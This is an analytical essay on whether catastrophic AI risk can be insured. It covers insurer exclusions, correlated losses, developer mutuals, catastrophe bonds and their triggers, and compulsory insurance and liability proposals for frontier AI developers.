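Insurers have a commercial reason to hold back from excluding AI, since a customer who loses AI cover may go to a competitor. In October 2026, Nick Studer, who runs the broking business at Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that Marsh would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer insisted on it. Marsh earns money by arranging policies, so it has an interest in clients thinking they are worth buying. The threat may still influence insurers more than the regulators' approval did. Marsh conceded in the same letter that autonomous agents create new exposures, and Verisk is considering further optional exclusions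 for them. Commercial policies usually last a year, so the renewals of early 2027 should show which insurers use the exclusion clauses they already have.

### What frontier developers can buy

In its stock market filing of October 26, 2026, quoted in National Law Review, Anthropic also warned that any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Better estimates of the probability would help with expertise but not with capacity.

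The specialist policies are tiny compared with Anthropic's revenue. IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* puts that revenue at $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, so a $50 million policy equals about 13 hours of revenue. According to the Wall Street Journal report, insurers sell such policies to the major developers partly to reassure regulators and investors, because a policy shows that an outsider has examined the risk and is willing to bear some of it. But a policy should reassure them only about small losses, because an insurer that can lose at most $50 million has little reason to investigate whether the developer could cause $20 billion of damage.

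Developers also use contracts to limit their liability. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability to a business customer at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and CSIS says other developers offer comparable terms, with an exception for copyright and similar claims. The cap doesn't bind people outside the contract who are harmed. But if a model failed and thousands of companies lost money, most of them could recover little from the developer and would turn to their own insurers.

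George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of the specialist insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest AI companies are willing and able to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that nobody sells it. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) also says that the largest developers can't get as much cover as they would like. Its evidence is the Financial Times report about OpenAI's $300 million of cover, which was mainly about lawsuits. Developers may want cover for copyright claims and claims over chatbots' part in suicides, which could cost billions, without wanting cover for a catastrophe. Insurers also tend to refuse to cover claims that are already under way, whatever they think of AI. Lewin-Smith's statement is therefore almost the only evidence that developers want catastrophe cover.

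### Testing four explanations

Nobody sells the larger policies, and there are several possible explanations. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* summarizes a study by Martin Eling, one of the economists who worked on the 2015 study of cyber insurability. He lists three kinds of AI loss that are hard to insure: failures that hit many organizations at once, losses for which responsibility is unclear, and extreme events with little data. A disagreement between buyer and seller about the probability is a fourth possible obstacle, and each of the four would lead to a different market.

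| Main obstacle | What the market should look like |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Insurers charge more for any AI risk with poor data, but will usually name a price |
| Disagreement | Insurers offer catastrophe cover, and developers decline it as overpriced |
| Correlated losses | Insurers accept a large loss from one company but refuse smaller losses that strike thousands together |
| Unclear liability | Cover for a buyer's own losses, or for duties set by contract, is easier to get than open-ended liability cover |

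Most of the available statements come from people with a financial interest in the market. Aon arranged OpenAI's cover and would earn more if insurers committed more money. Testudo benefits if investors believe there is large unmet demand. The warning in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) comes from Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI risk. These statements may still be true, but claims that others can check deserve more weight than claims about what unnamed customers want.

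**Correlated losses.** Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that led to 1,000 or 10,000 claims. A thousand claims of $50 million each would total $50 billion, roughly the point at which Trout and colleagues expect private cover to run out. Consistent with this, no product covers the combined losses from a shared model.

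Correlation between losses is a weaker explanation for the exclusions. Verisk's forms exclude even a single customer's injury from a chatbot's bad advice. An insurer worried only about correlation would exclude or cap losses from a failure at a major AI provider and keep covering isolated accidents. Leung and colleagues expect such clauses to be the first sign that correlation is what limits cover, but the exclusions insurers have filed so far apply to the technology itself.

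The risk of many policies paying out at once doesn't fully explain why one developer can't buy $2 billion of cover for its own liability, since that would be a single policy. But the same failure might also produce claims under thousands of customers' "silent" policies, which neither expressly cover nor exclude AI. In that case, insurers may already carry as much of the risk as they want. This is plausible, but insurers haven't measured their exposure well enough to show it.

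**Ambiguity.** Poor information is more consistent with the broad exclusions. In a 2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey described by CSIS, most answers about AI risk were based on opinion rather than data. Known losses also vary too widely to summarize easily, from 812 Canadian dollars for Air Canada's chatbot to $1.5 billion for Anthropic's copyright settlement.

But insurers have sold AI policies despite the ambiguity, which they can do by keeping limits low. Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company had each been selling AI liability cover for less than two years when Leung and colleagues wrote, and neither had published a claims record. The limits, $25 million to $50 million, look like caution by new insurers with little experience. Correlation alone can't explain them, because they are far below the loss that Kalinich thinks the industry could bear from one company.

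Ambiguity about probabilities should usually lead insurers to quote a very high price for a multi-billion-dollar policy rather than refuse to quote. They might refuse if they thought a developer was withholding information, as the reinsurers interviewed in the 1990s said they would. Nobody has published the quotes or the refusals.

Two sources give weak evidence that disagreement over probabilities isn't the main obstacle. If developers were turning down cover because they thought it overpriced, insurers would have offers that nobody accepts. Lewin-Smith describes the reverse, and Anthropic's warning also points to a shortage of supply. But without a price, this evidence can't rule out disagreement. In the earlier example, an insurer needed $220 million a year for a $2 billion policy that the developer valued at $2 million. That developer could truthfully say it wanted the cover and couldn't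 get it on reasonable terms, even though the two sides disagreed about what it was worth.

Ordinary businesses say they want AI cover too. In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, more than 90 percent saw a need for it, and over two thirds would pay at least 10 percent more in premiums for it. But Kenneally says most companies have not bought a specialist policy. Silent cover is a simpler explanation for this than the possibility that companies think the risk is smaller than insurers do. EconoFact notes that many specialist policies cover risks that existing policies may already include. A company that expects its existing policy to pay has little reason to buy another.

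**Unclear liability.** Munich Re's guarantee, the oldest of the specialist products, doesn't depend on what a court would decide, because a contract defines what the company owes. When an AI agent goes rogue, the victim's insurer is also more likely to pay than the operator's insurer. Both facts fit the prediction that legal uncertainty deters insurers. However, the startups sell liability policies with limits close to Munich Re's, so this uncertainty hasn't stopped insurers from selling small ones. Clearer law might not lead them to sell large ones. If a legislature made developers liable for every catastrophe their models caused, insurers would know what they were covering, but they would expect to pay more and would have no more capital than before.

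Correlated losses are therefore the best-supported reason why companies can't buy much cover against the failure of a shared model, and they would remain a problem even if everyone agreed on the probability. We can't yet tell from the evidence why cover for a single developer's liability is limited. A written quote for $2 billion of catastrophe cover would be better evidence than any of the statements above. If the developer rejected the probability estimate behind the insurer's price, the two would have a real disagreement. If most of the price was a charge for capital, a better forecast would do little to lower it.

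## Contracts that need less agreement about the probability

A buyer and an insurer who can't agree on the chance of a catastrophe may still be able to sign a contract. They can exclude the losses they disagree about, fix the price for only a year, or set the price after the losses are known. Each method leaves less to agree on in advance, but someone still pays if the estimate is wrong.

### Limits and layers

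Suppose a developer and an insurer are negotiating $2 billion of liability cover, and they agree about the probability of small accidents but not of large ones. The table shows the cover split into layers, on the simplifying assumption that any accident that reaches a layer uses all of it.

| Layer | Yearly chance: developer's estimate | Yearly chance: insurer's estimate | Expected loss: developer's estimate | Expected loss: insurer's estimate |
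|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $50 million | 5% | 5% | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| $50 million to $500 million | 1% | 2% | $4.5 million | $9 million |
| $500 million to $2 billion | 0.1% | 1% | $1.5 million | $15 million |

If the insurer sells the cover as a single policy, it needs to charge at least $26.5 million, but the developer values the cover at $8.5 million. If they split the cover into layers, the insurer can sell the first layer immediately, and perhaps the second if the developer is risk-averse enough. The insurer of the first layer doesn't need to know whether the worst accident would cost $1 billion or $100 billion, because it pays $50 million either way. A limit therefore removes disputes about the size of a loss, but the insurer still needs to know how often accidents happen.

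Homeland Security News Wire reports that Eling's study recommends narrowly defined cover and conservative limits for AI risks. That is sensible for insurers, but it leaves the developer and the victims to bear the losses from a catastrophe.

Other sellers may take the upper layers. In late 2025 the insurer Beazley covered part of its own cyber losses by selling catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a defined disaster happens. One group of these bonds covered a share of losses between $500 million and $600 million. Artemis, a news service for this market, reported a modelled 2.33 percent chance that losses would reach $500 million and an expected loss to investors of 2.05 percent of their money. If losses reached the layer, investors would therefore lose 88 percent of their money on average (2.05 divided by 2.33), so they mainly needed a view on the probability of reaching it. They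 didn't have to share Beazley's view of smaller losses, but the winner's curse still applies to each layer separately.

### One-year terms

Most commercial policies last a year, so an insurer that misjudges the probability of a frequent loss can correct its price at renewal. If it charges for a 1 percent annual chance that a chatbot causes a $100,000 loss, and the true chance is 2 percent, it undercharges by about $1,000 per policy. If the price were fixed for five years, it would undercharge by about $5,000.

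Catastrophes are too rare for insurers to correct their prices in time by selling short policies and repricing them at renewal. An insurer that charges for a 0.1 percent annual chance of a $2 billion loss, when the true chance is 1 percent, will probably renew at the same price every year until the disaster happens, and then owe the full $2 billion. The short term only saves it from covering a second disaster at the old price.

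After a catastrophe, buyers can lose their cover when they most need it, even if they had nothing to do with the accident. Trout and colleagues describe how, after September 11, companies couldn't meet the insurance requirements in their bank loans, which grounded airlines and stopped major construction projects. They warn that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off a slowdown, and that a sudden withdrawal of insurance would make this worse.

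A buyer could pay extra for the right to renew at, say, no more than three times the current premium. But to price that right, the insurer has to estimate how likely it is that its own estimate of the probability will more than triple before renewal, and the two sides could disagree about that too.

### Paying after the losses are known

In 1962 the economist Karl Borch studied how insurers would trade risks that tend to strike together. He showed that each would end up with a share of the same combined losses, as if they all belonged to one mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Trading can remove the risk from an insurer's own bad luck, but not the risk that everyone shares. In 1974 John Marshall contrasted this principle of mutuality with insurance based on reserves. An insurer that relies on reserves charges a fixed premium and has to know how much money to hold, while members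 of a mutual can share whatever the losses turn out to be.

Doherty and Kleindorfer (2003), in *Ambiguity and the Insurance of Catastrophic Losses*, apply this idea to losses whose probability is ambiguous. They point out that an unknown expected loss is a problem mainly because policyholders pay in advance. The problem would nearly disappear if policyholders paid afterwards.

In the earlier example of 1,000 homes, the two modelling firms' estimates implied an expected loss of either $500 or $2,000 per home. An ordinary insurer has to pick a figure in advance. A mutual could instead collect a provisional $1,250 from each member without deciding which firm is right. If 20 members had losses, everyone would owe another $750 as a retrospective premium, and if only five did, everyone would get $750 back. The pool spreads losses between lucky and unlucky members, and the members jointly bear the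 error in the estimate.

### A mutual of five developers

Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual for frontier developers because they don't expect ordinary insurers and reinsurers to supply most of the money for catastrophe cover. Suppose five developers form a mutual, each deposit $20 million, and agree to split any further losses equally. If one of them then causes $2 billion of damage, the deposits pay the first $100 million and each member owes another $380 million.

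Before the accident, some members might have put each developer's yearly chance of causing such a loss at 0.1 percent, and others at 1 percent. An outside insurer would have had to decide whether each developer's expected yearly loss was $2 million or $20 million. The mutual doesn't have to decide, because it returns deposits that turn out not to be needed.

The members do have to agree on how risky they are compared with one another. Suppose four members each have a 0.1 percent chance a year of causing a $2 billion loss, and the fifth has a 1 percent chance. Each careful member's expected loss is $2 million a year, but with equal shares it can expect to pay $5.6 million. If every developer believes it is one of the careful ones, equal shares will seem unfair to all five. Outside inspectors could set unequal shares. The members would then have to accept the inspectors' comparison of their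 risks, but they still wouldn't have to accept any particular probability.

Doherty and Kleindorfer's model shows why developers might join anyway. In the model, a company that dislikes ambiguity evaluates a risk as

(1 − *c*) × expected cost + *c* × worst possible cost

where *c*, between 0 and 1, measures how much it dislikes ambiguity. Let *c* be 0.1, and suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that exactly one of the five developers, equally likely to be any of them, causes the $2 billion loss. A developer on its own has an expected loss of $4 million and a worst case of $2 billion, so the risk seems to it as bad as a certain cost of about $204 million. In the mutual, its expected loss is still $4 million, but its worst case is $400 million, and the risk seems only as bad as a cost of $44 million.

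The model assumes that the catastrophe hits only one member. If the same flaw made all five developers' AI models fail and each failure created a $2 billion liability, each developer would owe $2 billion with or without the mutual. Doherty and Kleindorfer find that a reinsurer could help in that case only if it disliked ambiguity less than the company it insured.

Frontier developers probably fall somewhere in between. They use similar training methods and buy chips from the same suppliers, and a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. If *n* equally risky members share losses equally, and ρ is the correlation between any two members' losses, then

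variability of a member's share ÷ variability of its own losses = √(1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)ρ)

with variability measured by the standard deviation. Five members with independent losses would reduce their variability to 45 percent of what each would face alone. With a correlation of one half, they would reduce it only to 77 percent, and even 1,000 such members could get it no lower than 71 percent. By comparison, the American nuclear industry spreads its retrospective premiums over 95 reactors. If losses at the reactors were independent, the ratio would be about 10 percent.

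The mutual also depends on its members' ability to pay. If the developer that caused the accident went bankrupt, the other four would owe $475 million each instead of $380 million. If a second member failed, the remaining three would owe $633 million each. Several members could easily fail at once because, as Trout and colleagues note, an accident on the scale of Three Mile Island would hurt every frontier developer. The richest developers could pay their share of a $2 billion loss without much trouble. For a $20 billion loss, each member would owe nearly $4 billion, which a smaller company might not have.

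Doherty and Kleindorfer suggest larger deposits or capital requirements to protect against members not paying their shares. If each of the five developers set aside its full $400 million, and capital cost 10 percent a year, together they would pay $200 million a year, the same capital charge as for the $2 billion policy described earlier. The mutual is cheap only because its members make small deposits and accept the risk that some of the others won't pay.

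Sharing losses also weakens the incentive to contain them. In Doherty and Kleindorfer's model, the member that suffers the loss has full cover and makes no effort to limit the damage. Among the five developers, the one responsible has some incentive because it pays a fifth of the claims. But if a $100 million emergency response would prevent $300 million of claims, that developer would save only $60 million in claims and might not respond. The mutual could refund the cost of the response or require the developer to bear more of the loss.

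Trout and colleagues argue that mutuals have the best record of combining financial protection with effective oversight of their members, citing the nuclear industry's mutual as an example. The comparison seems optimistic for AI. Nuclear utilities mostly served different regions and had little to lose by showing each other how they ran their plants. Frontier developers compete for the same customers and would have to reveal test results to their rivals, or at least to inspectors their rivals helped choose.

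### How a catastrophe bond works

A catastrophe bond avoids the risk of unpaid shares because investors put up all the money in advance. The insurer AXIS arranged the first public bond for cyber risks in November 2023, for $75 million. Using the coupon reported by Insurance Journal (2023), the bond works as follows:

1. A special-purpose company, set up only for this contract, sells the bonds to investors.
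2. The company puts the $75 million in a fund that holds US Treasury securities, as collateral.
3. AXIS pays a coupon of 9.75 percent a year, or about $7.3 million, which investors receive on top of the fund's own return.
4. If a cyber catastrophe meets the conditions in the contract, called the trigger, the company pays AXIS from the collateral and investors lose that money.
5. If no such catastrophe happens within two years, investors get their $75 million back.

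AXIS doesn't have to worry about whether investors can pay, and investors can't lose more than $75 million however wrong their estimate is. AXIS also keeps its cover for two years even if opinion about the risk changes. The two sides still have to agree on the coupon, but as with the fully funded $2 billion policy, much of it pays for capital.

The drawback is that the same collateral can't also back other policies. In Mondaq's *Commingling Of Risks*, the lawyer Brad Adderley gives this as a reason why bond investors could take only part of the risk of new data centres. The bonds planned for these data centres would do little for the victims of an AI catastrophe anyway. Singh explains in *Why insurers are turning to hedge funds* that they would mainly cover earthquake and hurricane damage to the buildings.

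### The proposal for an AI bond

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, a January 2026 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, proposes bonds that would cover harm caused by AI. Frontier developers would sponsor the bonds directly and pay the coupons. Each developer's coupon would depend on an independent index of its safety practices, so safer developers would pay less.

The proposal sets the coupon with this formula:

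coupon = expected loss + risk multiple × expected loss

It assumes that investors expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year and want a risk multiple of 4 to 6, which gives a coupon of 10 to 14 percent. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the total of $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover.

The coupon is plausible if investors treat AI much as they now treat cyber risk. Beazley's bonds for cyber losses above $500 million, with an expected loss of 2.05 percent, sold at 10.5 percent over the return on the collateral, according to Artemis. But investors demanded more for the first cyber bonds, which paid on average more than eight times their expected loss, compared with about four times for other hard-to-model risks such as volcanic eruptions (Geneva Association, 2024). At eight times, an AI bond with a 2 percent expected loss would pay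 16 percent, and $50 million a year would buy only about $310 million of cover.

Even $500 million would cover only a quarter of the $2 billion policy and 2.5 percent of a $20 billion liability. Insurers that specialize in AI, cited in the Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, put the biggest developers' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. According to the proposal, its figure is a floor and the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. For comparison, all cyber catastrophe bonds in the public market totaled $1.235 billion at the end of 2025, according to Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced*.

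Developers could afford more than $10 million. A $20 billion catastrophe bond with a 12 percent coupon would cost $2.4 billion a year, about 7 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue in early 2026. Finding investors would be harder. Artemis (2026) counted $65.6 billion of catastrophe bonds outstanding for all risks in June 2026, so this bond alone would equal nearly a third of the market.

### Choosing the trigger

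The two sides also have to agree on what counts as an AI catastrophe. AI Frontiers considers three kinds of trigger.

Basing the payment on a court ruling would match it to the developer's actual liability, but victims could wait years for a ruling while investors' money stayed locked up. Most public cyber bonds run for two or three years, so a bond might mature before the court ruled, and the contract would have to specify what happened to the collateral until the ruling.

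A contract could pay much faster if the trigger were a measured event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources. But it might then fail to pay for a real catastrophe, or pay for a harmless incident. The reinsurer Hannover Re has a small cyber bond of this kind, which pays according to how long a major cloud provider's services are down. A similar bond could work for a failure at an AI provider, since customers can time an outage. A measurement for an AI-assisted pathogen would be much harder to define.

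The third option is to pay when AI-related losses across the whole industry pass a set total, so nobody has to prove which developer was responsible. But a careful developer's bond would pay out because of a careless rival, which weakens the incentive to be careful. Someone would also have to add up the losses, which insurers may not have recorded as AI claims.

AI Frontiers suggests combining two triggers, so that a measured event moves the money into escrow and a court ruling releases it. This would secure the money quickly, though victims would still have to wait for the ruling.

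A short contract can still leave investors unsure of what they have covered. The Geneva Association reports that, after the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, some investors in cyber bonds were apparently unaware that an accident, and not only an attack, might trigger the bonds. The losses from the outage were probably too small to trigger any of them.

### What the price would reveal

The economist Tyler Cowen wishes people who warn of an AI catastrophe would bet on it. If they are right, markets should begin to react before the disaster. Hindustan Times' *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse*, which quotes him, argues that such bets are hard to place. For example, fear of AI-assisted hacking has helped raise the share prices of security companies such as CrowdStrike, but nobody can work out the chance of a catastrophe from those prices. A bond that pays only after a defined AI catastrophe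 might seem to solve this, since its coupon depends directly on that chance.

But the coupon also depends on the risk multiple, which nobody observes separately. By AI Frontiers' formula, all of the following would produce a 12 percent coupon:

| Expected loss | Risk multiple |
|---|---|
| 1% | 11 |
| 2% | 5 |
| 3% | 3 |
| 6% | 1 |

Someone who saw only the coupon couldn't tell these apart. The coupon does give an upper limit on the investor's expected loss, because an investor who expected to lose more than 12 percent a year to catastrophes would expect to lose money overall.

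Beazley's cyber bonds show how much the multiple can change. According to Artemis' *Cyber cat bond “innovation premium” largely eroded*, Beazley's 2024 bonds had an average expected loss of 1.15 percent and paid 12.25 percent over the return on the collateral. Its next bonds, in late 2025, had a higher expected loss, 1.39 percent, but paid 8.83 percent. Inferring the probability from the price would suggest that the risk had fallen by more than a quarter, when the modeled risk had risen by a fifth. Brokers at Gallagher Securities said that the extra return investors had demanded for an unfamiliar product had disappeared. The rating agency AM Best thought some of it remained, and suggested that prices might have fallen because Beazley had told investors more about its business. Investors may also have thought the models were too pessimistic, and the price alone can't show which explanation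 is right.

Disagreement among investors distorts the price further. For example, ten funds might each have $50 million to invest in an AI bond and want a risk multiple of 5. Their estimates of the expected loss run from 0.5 to 5 percent in half-point steps. To sell a $150 million bond, the developer needs only the three most optimistic funds. The least optimistic of the three expects a loss of 1.5 percent, so the coupon is 9 percent, although the average estimate of all ten funds would imply 16.5 percent. To sell $500 million, the developer needs all ten funds and has to pay 30 percent, more than three times the coupon on the smaller bond, even though no fund has changed its estimate.

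If betting against the bond were easy, pessimists would push the price back towards the average. The economist Edward Miller argued in 1977 that optimists set the price of a share when such bets are difficult. The same should apply to catastrophe bonds. A pessimistic fund would have to borrow bonds and sell them, but the Geneva Association found that only about 10 to 15 investors took part in the early cyber deals, and that many investors in this market hold their bonds until they mature. Morningstar's *Catastrophe Bond Fund Guide* warns that market prices may differ significantly from what the bonds are worth because there is so little trading.

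The link between AI catastrophes and share prices, by contrast, pushes the coupon up. Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes have little effect on the stock market. AI Frontiers concedes that a catastrophe large enough to trigger an AI bond would probably also make AI shares fall sharply. This could hurt most investors badly, since Trout and colleagues report that leading AI companies have produced about three quarters of the returns on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, since ChatGPT's launch. An investor who minds losing a dollar in a crash twice as much as at other times would treat a 2 percent expected loss on an AI bond like a 4 percent expected loss unrelated to the market. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could hedge by betting against technology shares, but they would presumably want a higher coupon to cover the cost.

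AI Frontiers also argues that if the bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, this would suggest that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It might, but investors could also refuse to buy because they distrusted the trigger or because their funds' rules didn't allow it. Sales may also be low because insurers don't want to issue bonds. By September 2026, insurers had issued no new public cyber bonds that year. In Artemis' *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (2026), Brittany Baker of the modelling firm CyberCube explained that ordinary reinsurance had become cheaper, and that investors wanted to buy more of the bonds than insurers wanted to sell.

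We can learn little about AI catastrophes in particular from the existing cyber bonds. The investment manager Man Group, cited in Artemis' *Reinsurance linked investment* (2026), expects these bonds to be fairly well protected from more capable AI models, because they pay only after a single very large event. A thousand separate AI-assisted attacks might cost an insurer as much as one such event without triggering its bond.

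Trout and colleagues doubt that bonds would uncover much new information, because developers know far more than investors and someone still has to do a costly assessment before the sale. In Beazley's case, investors received estimates from two modelling firms that had both seen Beazley's detailed underwriting data. The price of an AI bond would similarly depend on what developers disclosed.

Bond prices could be more useful for comparing developers. If two developers sold bonds on the same day, with the same size, term and trigger, investors' general appetite for risk would affect both coupons by about the same proportion. Coupons of 10 and 15 percent would then suggest that investors thought the second developer's expected loss was 50 percent higher than the first's, whether they put the losses at 2 and 3 percent or at 1 and 1.5 percent. A mutual needs this kind of comparison to divide losses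 among its members.

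## Compulsory cover and government backstops

A mutual or a catastrophe bond works only if developers choose to use it. Governments can require developers to hold cover, require insurers to sell it, or promise to pay the largest losses themselves. The table shows which obstacle each policy removes.

| Policy | Obstacle it removes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | An optimistic developer can decline cover | Whether anyone will sell it |
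| Compulsory joint pool of insurers | Insurers can decline to sell | What the pool should charge |
| Strict liability | Victims have to prove fault | Whether the developer can pay |
| Audits and incident reports | Developers know things that insurers don't | How likely a catastrophe is, given the same facts |
| Government backstop | Insurers could lose more than they own | What taxpayers should charge for the risk |

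These policies change who has to act on an estimate of a catastrophe's probability and who pays if the estimate is wrong, but none of them settles what the probability is.

### A mandate for frontier developers

In December 2025, Trout proposed that a few frontier developers should have to insure their liability for named catastrophes, with a limit of about $2 billion or more. The policies would have to cover causes that insurers usually exclude, such as failures of critical infrastructure and chemical or biological weapons. The insurer would need a strong credit rating, such as an A from AM Best, and could not be a pure captive, which is an insurer that covers only the company that owns it.

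Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, could gain business from such a law. Trout says the company did not pay for the research, which had support from the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and the Centre for the Governance of AI.

Trout warns against a mandate that would make many AI companies and their business customers hold about $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm. Several insurers would probably compete to sell those policies. They would exclude catastrophes if the law let them, and learn what the other risks cost from claims as they came in. The largest developers would use captives (insurers they own), as Google and Microsoft already do for other risks. A developer that pays premiums to its own captive is still relying on its own estimate of the risk.

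The $2 billion mandate has the opposite problem, because nobody sells that much cover. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that a few would offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, at an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit. Cyber policies typically cost 0.05 to 0.5 percent. At Trout's rates, a $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. Trout expects cover to be unavailable much above $500 million.

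These are informal estimates, not quotes that a developer could accept. They are also weak evidence of how likely insurers think a catastrophe is, because the cost of capital alone could explain prices this high.

In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) proposes filling the gap in supply with a mutual as the carrot and a joint underwriting association as the stick. The association is a pool through which the government makes insurers offer the cover together. Trout expects it to charge more and do less to prevent losses than the mutual, which could borrow its members' engineers. Rival developers might worry that a mutual would break competition law. Trout replies that a federal statute already exempts insurers from much of that law. The mutual still couldn't arbitrarily shut out a competitor.

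The credit-rating requirement could make the mutual much less attractive. A rating agency might not give an A to an insurer that relies on promises from five companies that could fail together. If the agency required the full $2 billion in advance, the mutual would lose the savings that come from small deposits.

Neither insurers nor buyers can opt out of the compulsory pool, so a regulator would probably have to approve the price. If the pool set aside the full $2 billion, the price would depend mostly on the return the regulator allowed insurers on the capital they had to commit, and hardly at all on the disputed probability.

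### The liability behind the policy

The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025), written in response to a draft California report on frontier AI, argue that insurance probably won't work without liability. Several proposals from 2026 would change liability in opposite directions.

An Illinois bill would protect frontier developers from civil liability when their models are used to kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause $1 billion of property damage, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the official synopsis, lists requirements for safety protocols and transparency reports. If a developer with that protection had to buy a $2 billion liability policy, the policy would be cheap and of little use to victims of such a disaster.

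The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, uses similar thresholds but would make developers liable whether or not they were at fault. If several developers contributed to a model, victims could collect the full amount from any of them. But the bill doesn't require insurance, so victims could still go unpaid if the developers had too few assets.

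It would also void any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify a frontier developer. The drafters probably had developers' customers in mind. But an insurance policy is also a promise to indemnify, so a court that read the clause literally could strike down the cover that victims would need.

In a 2024 paper, Trout proposed combining compulsory insurance with liability that is strict, capped and exclusive. Exclusive liability means victims can sue only the developer, not its suppliers or customers. This would help with correlated losses, because one accident could no longer lead to liability claims under thousands of customers' policies, though victims' own property and cyber insurers would still have to pay. Trout suggests that raising the cap far above $200 billion would make developers do less business but not take more care.

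The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress in July 2026, would require audits and incident reports from large developers and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists no insurance requirement and no backstop. The act would stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, but insurance isn't on that list, so a state could perhaps still require it. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* reports that the competing bills in Congress are unlikely to advance soon.

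### Would insurers make AI safer?

Compulsory insurance could pay victims without preventing any accidents. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, expect roughly this outcome, because cyber insurers' crude pricing gave customers little reason to improve their security. Those insurers rely mainly on long questionnaires, which can show that a company encrypts its data but not that it does so properly. Schwarcz and Wolff think AI will be even harder to assess, because insurers have less data and experts don't agree on how to make the systems secure.

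An insurer can also reduce its claims without reducing harm. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how lawyers supplied by cyber insurers sometimes discourage investigators from recording which safeguards were in place during an attack, because victims could use the record in court. Leaving out this information may save the insurer money on a lawsuit, but it makes the next attack harder to prevent.

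Trout agrees that this happens and proposes strict liability as part of the remedy. Hiding evidence of negligence is less useful if victims don't have to prove negligence. Trout also points out that cyber insurers have begun to scan customers' systems continuously, and that testing an AI model until it fails costs much less than doing the same to a nuclear reactor.

The number of customers also affects how thoroughly an insurer can inspect each one. An insurer with 10,000 small policies can't afford thorough inspections, but a pool that insured five developers could spend $10 million a year inspecting each of them, which would add only 5 percent to a $200 million premium. Schwarcz and Wolff's argument therefore seems more convincing for businesses that use AI than for the companies that build it. But inspectors can only require safeguards they have reason to think will work, and they may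 not know of any for the worst accidents.

Insurance can also create moral hazard, since a developer with $2 billion of cover has less to lose from an accident. Trout argues that insurance can still reduce harm when companies were taking too little care to begin with, provided that the insurer's requirements increase care by more than the cover reduces it. Studies of pollution insurance give this some support. Cover for large accidents, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, seems to have made companies more careful, although cover for small, frequent spills seems to have had little effect or made some companies less careful. However, engineers know how to stop a tank from leaking, while AI developers have no equally dependable way to stop a model from helping a terrorist.

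The limit also affects which accidents an insurer tries to prevent. An insurer that can lose no more than $2 billion would concentrate on the most likely accidents costing more than that, which may not be the ones that worry the public most.

### When an insurer decides who may operate

If the law required $2 billion of cover and nobody sold it, no frontier developer could operate legally, and the mandate would become a ban that no legislature had debated. Trout calls a halt to AI development for lack of insurance a pyrrhic victory, which is why the proposal includes the compulsory pool. Even with a pool, an underwriter who put the probability of a catastrophe at 5 percent instead of 0.5 percent could refuse to cover a model until the developer changed it, which would give the underwriter's guess the force of a regulation.

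Conversely, a developer could present its policy as proof that an independent expert considered its model safe, when the insurer had agreed only to cover up to $2 billion in losses for a premium it found acceptable.

CSIS acknowledges that insurers are not democratically accountable and don't have to weigh any public interest beyond their own losses. It replies that federal law has often been politically impossible or out of date by the time it passed, while cyber insurers at least kept pace with the technology. Schwarcz and Wolff draw the opposite lesson from cyber insurance, because they think insurers did little to improve security. CSIS also concedes that the cyber market never developed a good way to verify what customers were doing. Insurers' speed is a weak argument for relying on them if they achieved little.

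Another worry is that effective private inspection would leave the government with no reason to develop its own expertise. Trout accepts that this could happen, but replies that insurers sometimes test a safety measure that governments later make compulsory, as with airbags. Officials would also need to learn a good deal about AI to run Trout's scheme well, because they would have to choose which catastrophes to name, approve the pool's prices and decide whether its inspections were adequate.

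### What audits and incident data can settle

All sides of this debate want more information. CSIS recommends a federal database to which companies would report minor incidents voluntarily and anonymously, as pilots report near misses. They would have to report severe incidents in areas such as healthcare. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that gives frontier developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. Schwarcz and Wolff also want compulsory reporting, and note that the United States waited two decades for insurers to collect cyber data before it passed a reporting law in 2022.

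CSIS also wants state and federal officials to set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each line of cover includes AI, excludes it or leaves the question open. Lloyd's of London ordered its insurers to do something similar for cyber risks in 2019. These declarations would help an insurer find out how many of its policies one AI failure could affect, even if it doesn't know how likely that failure is.

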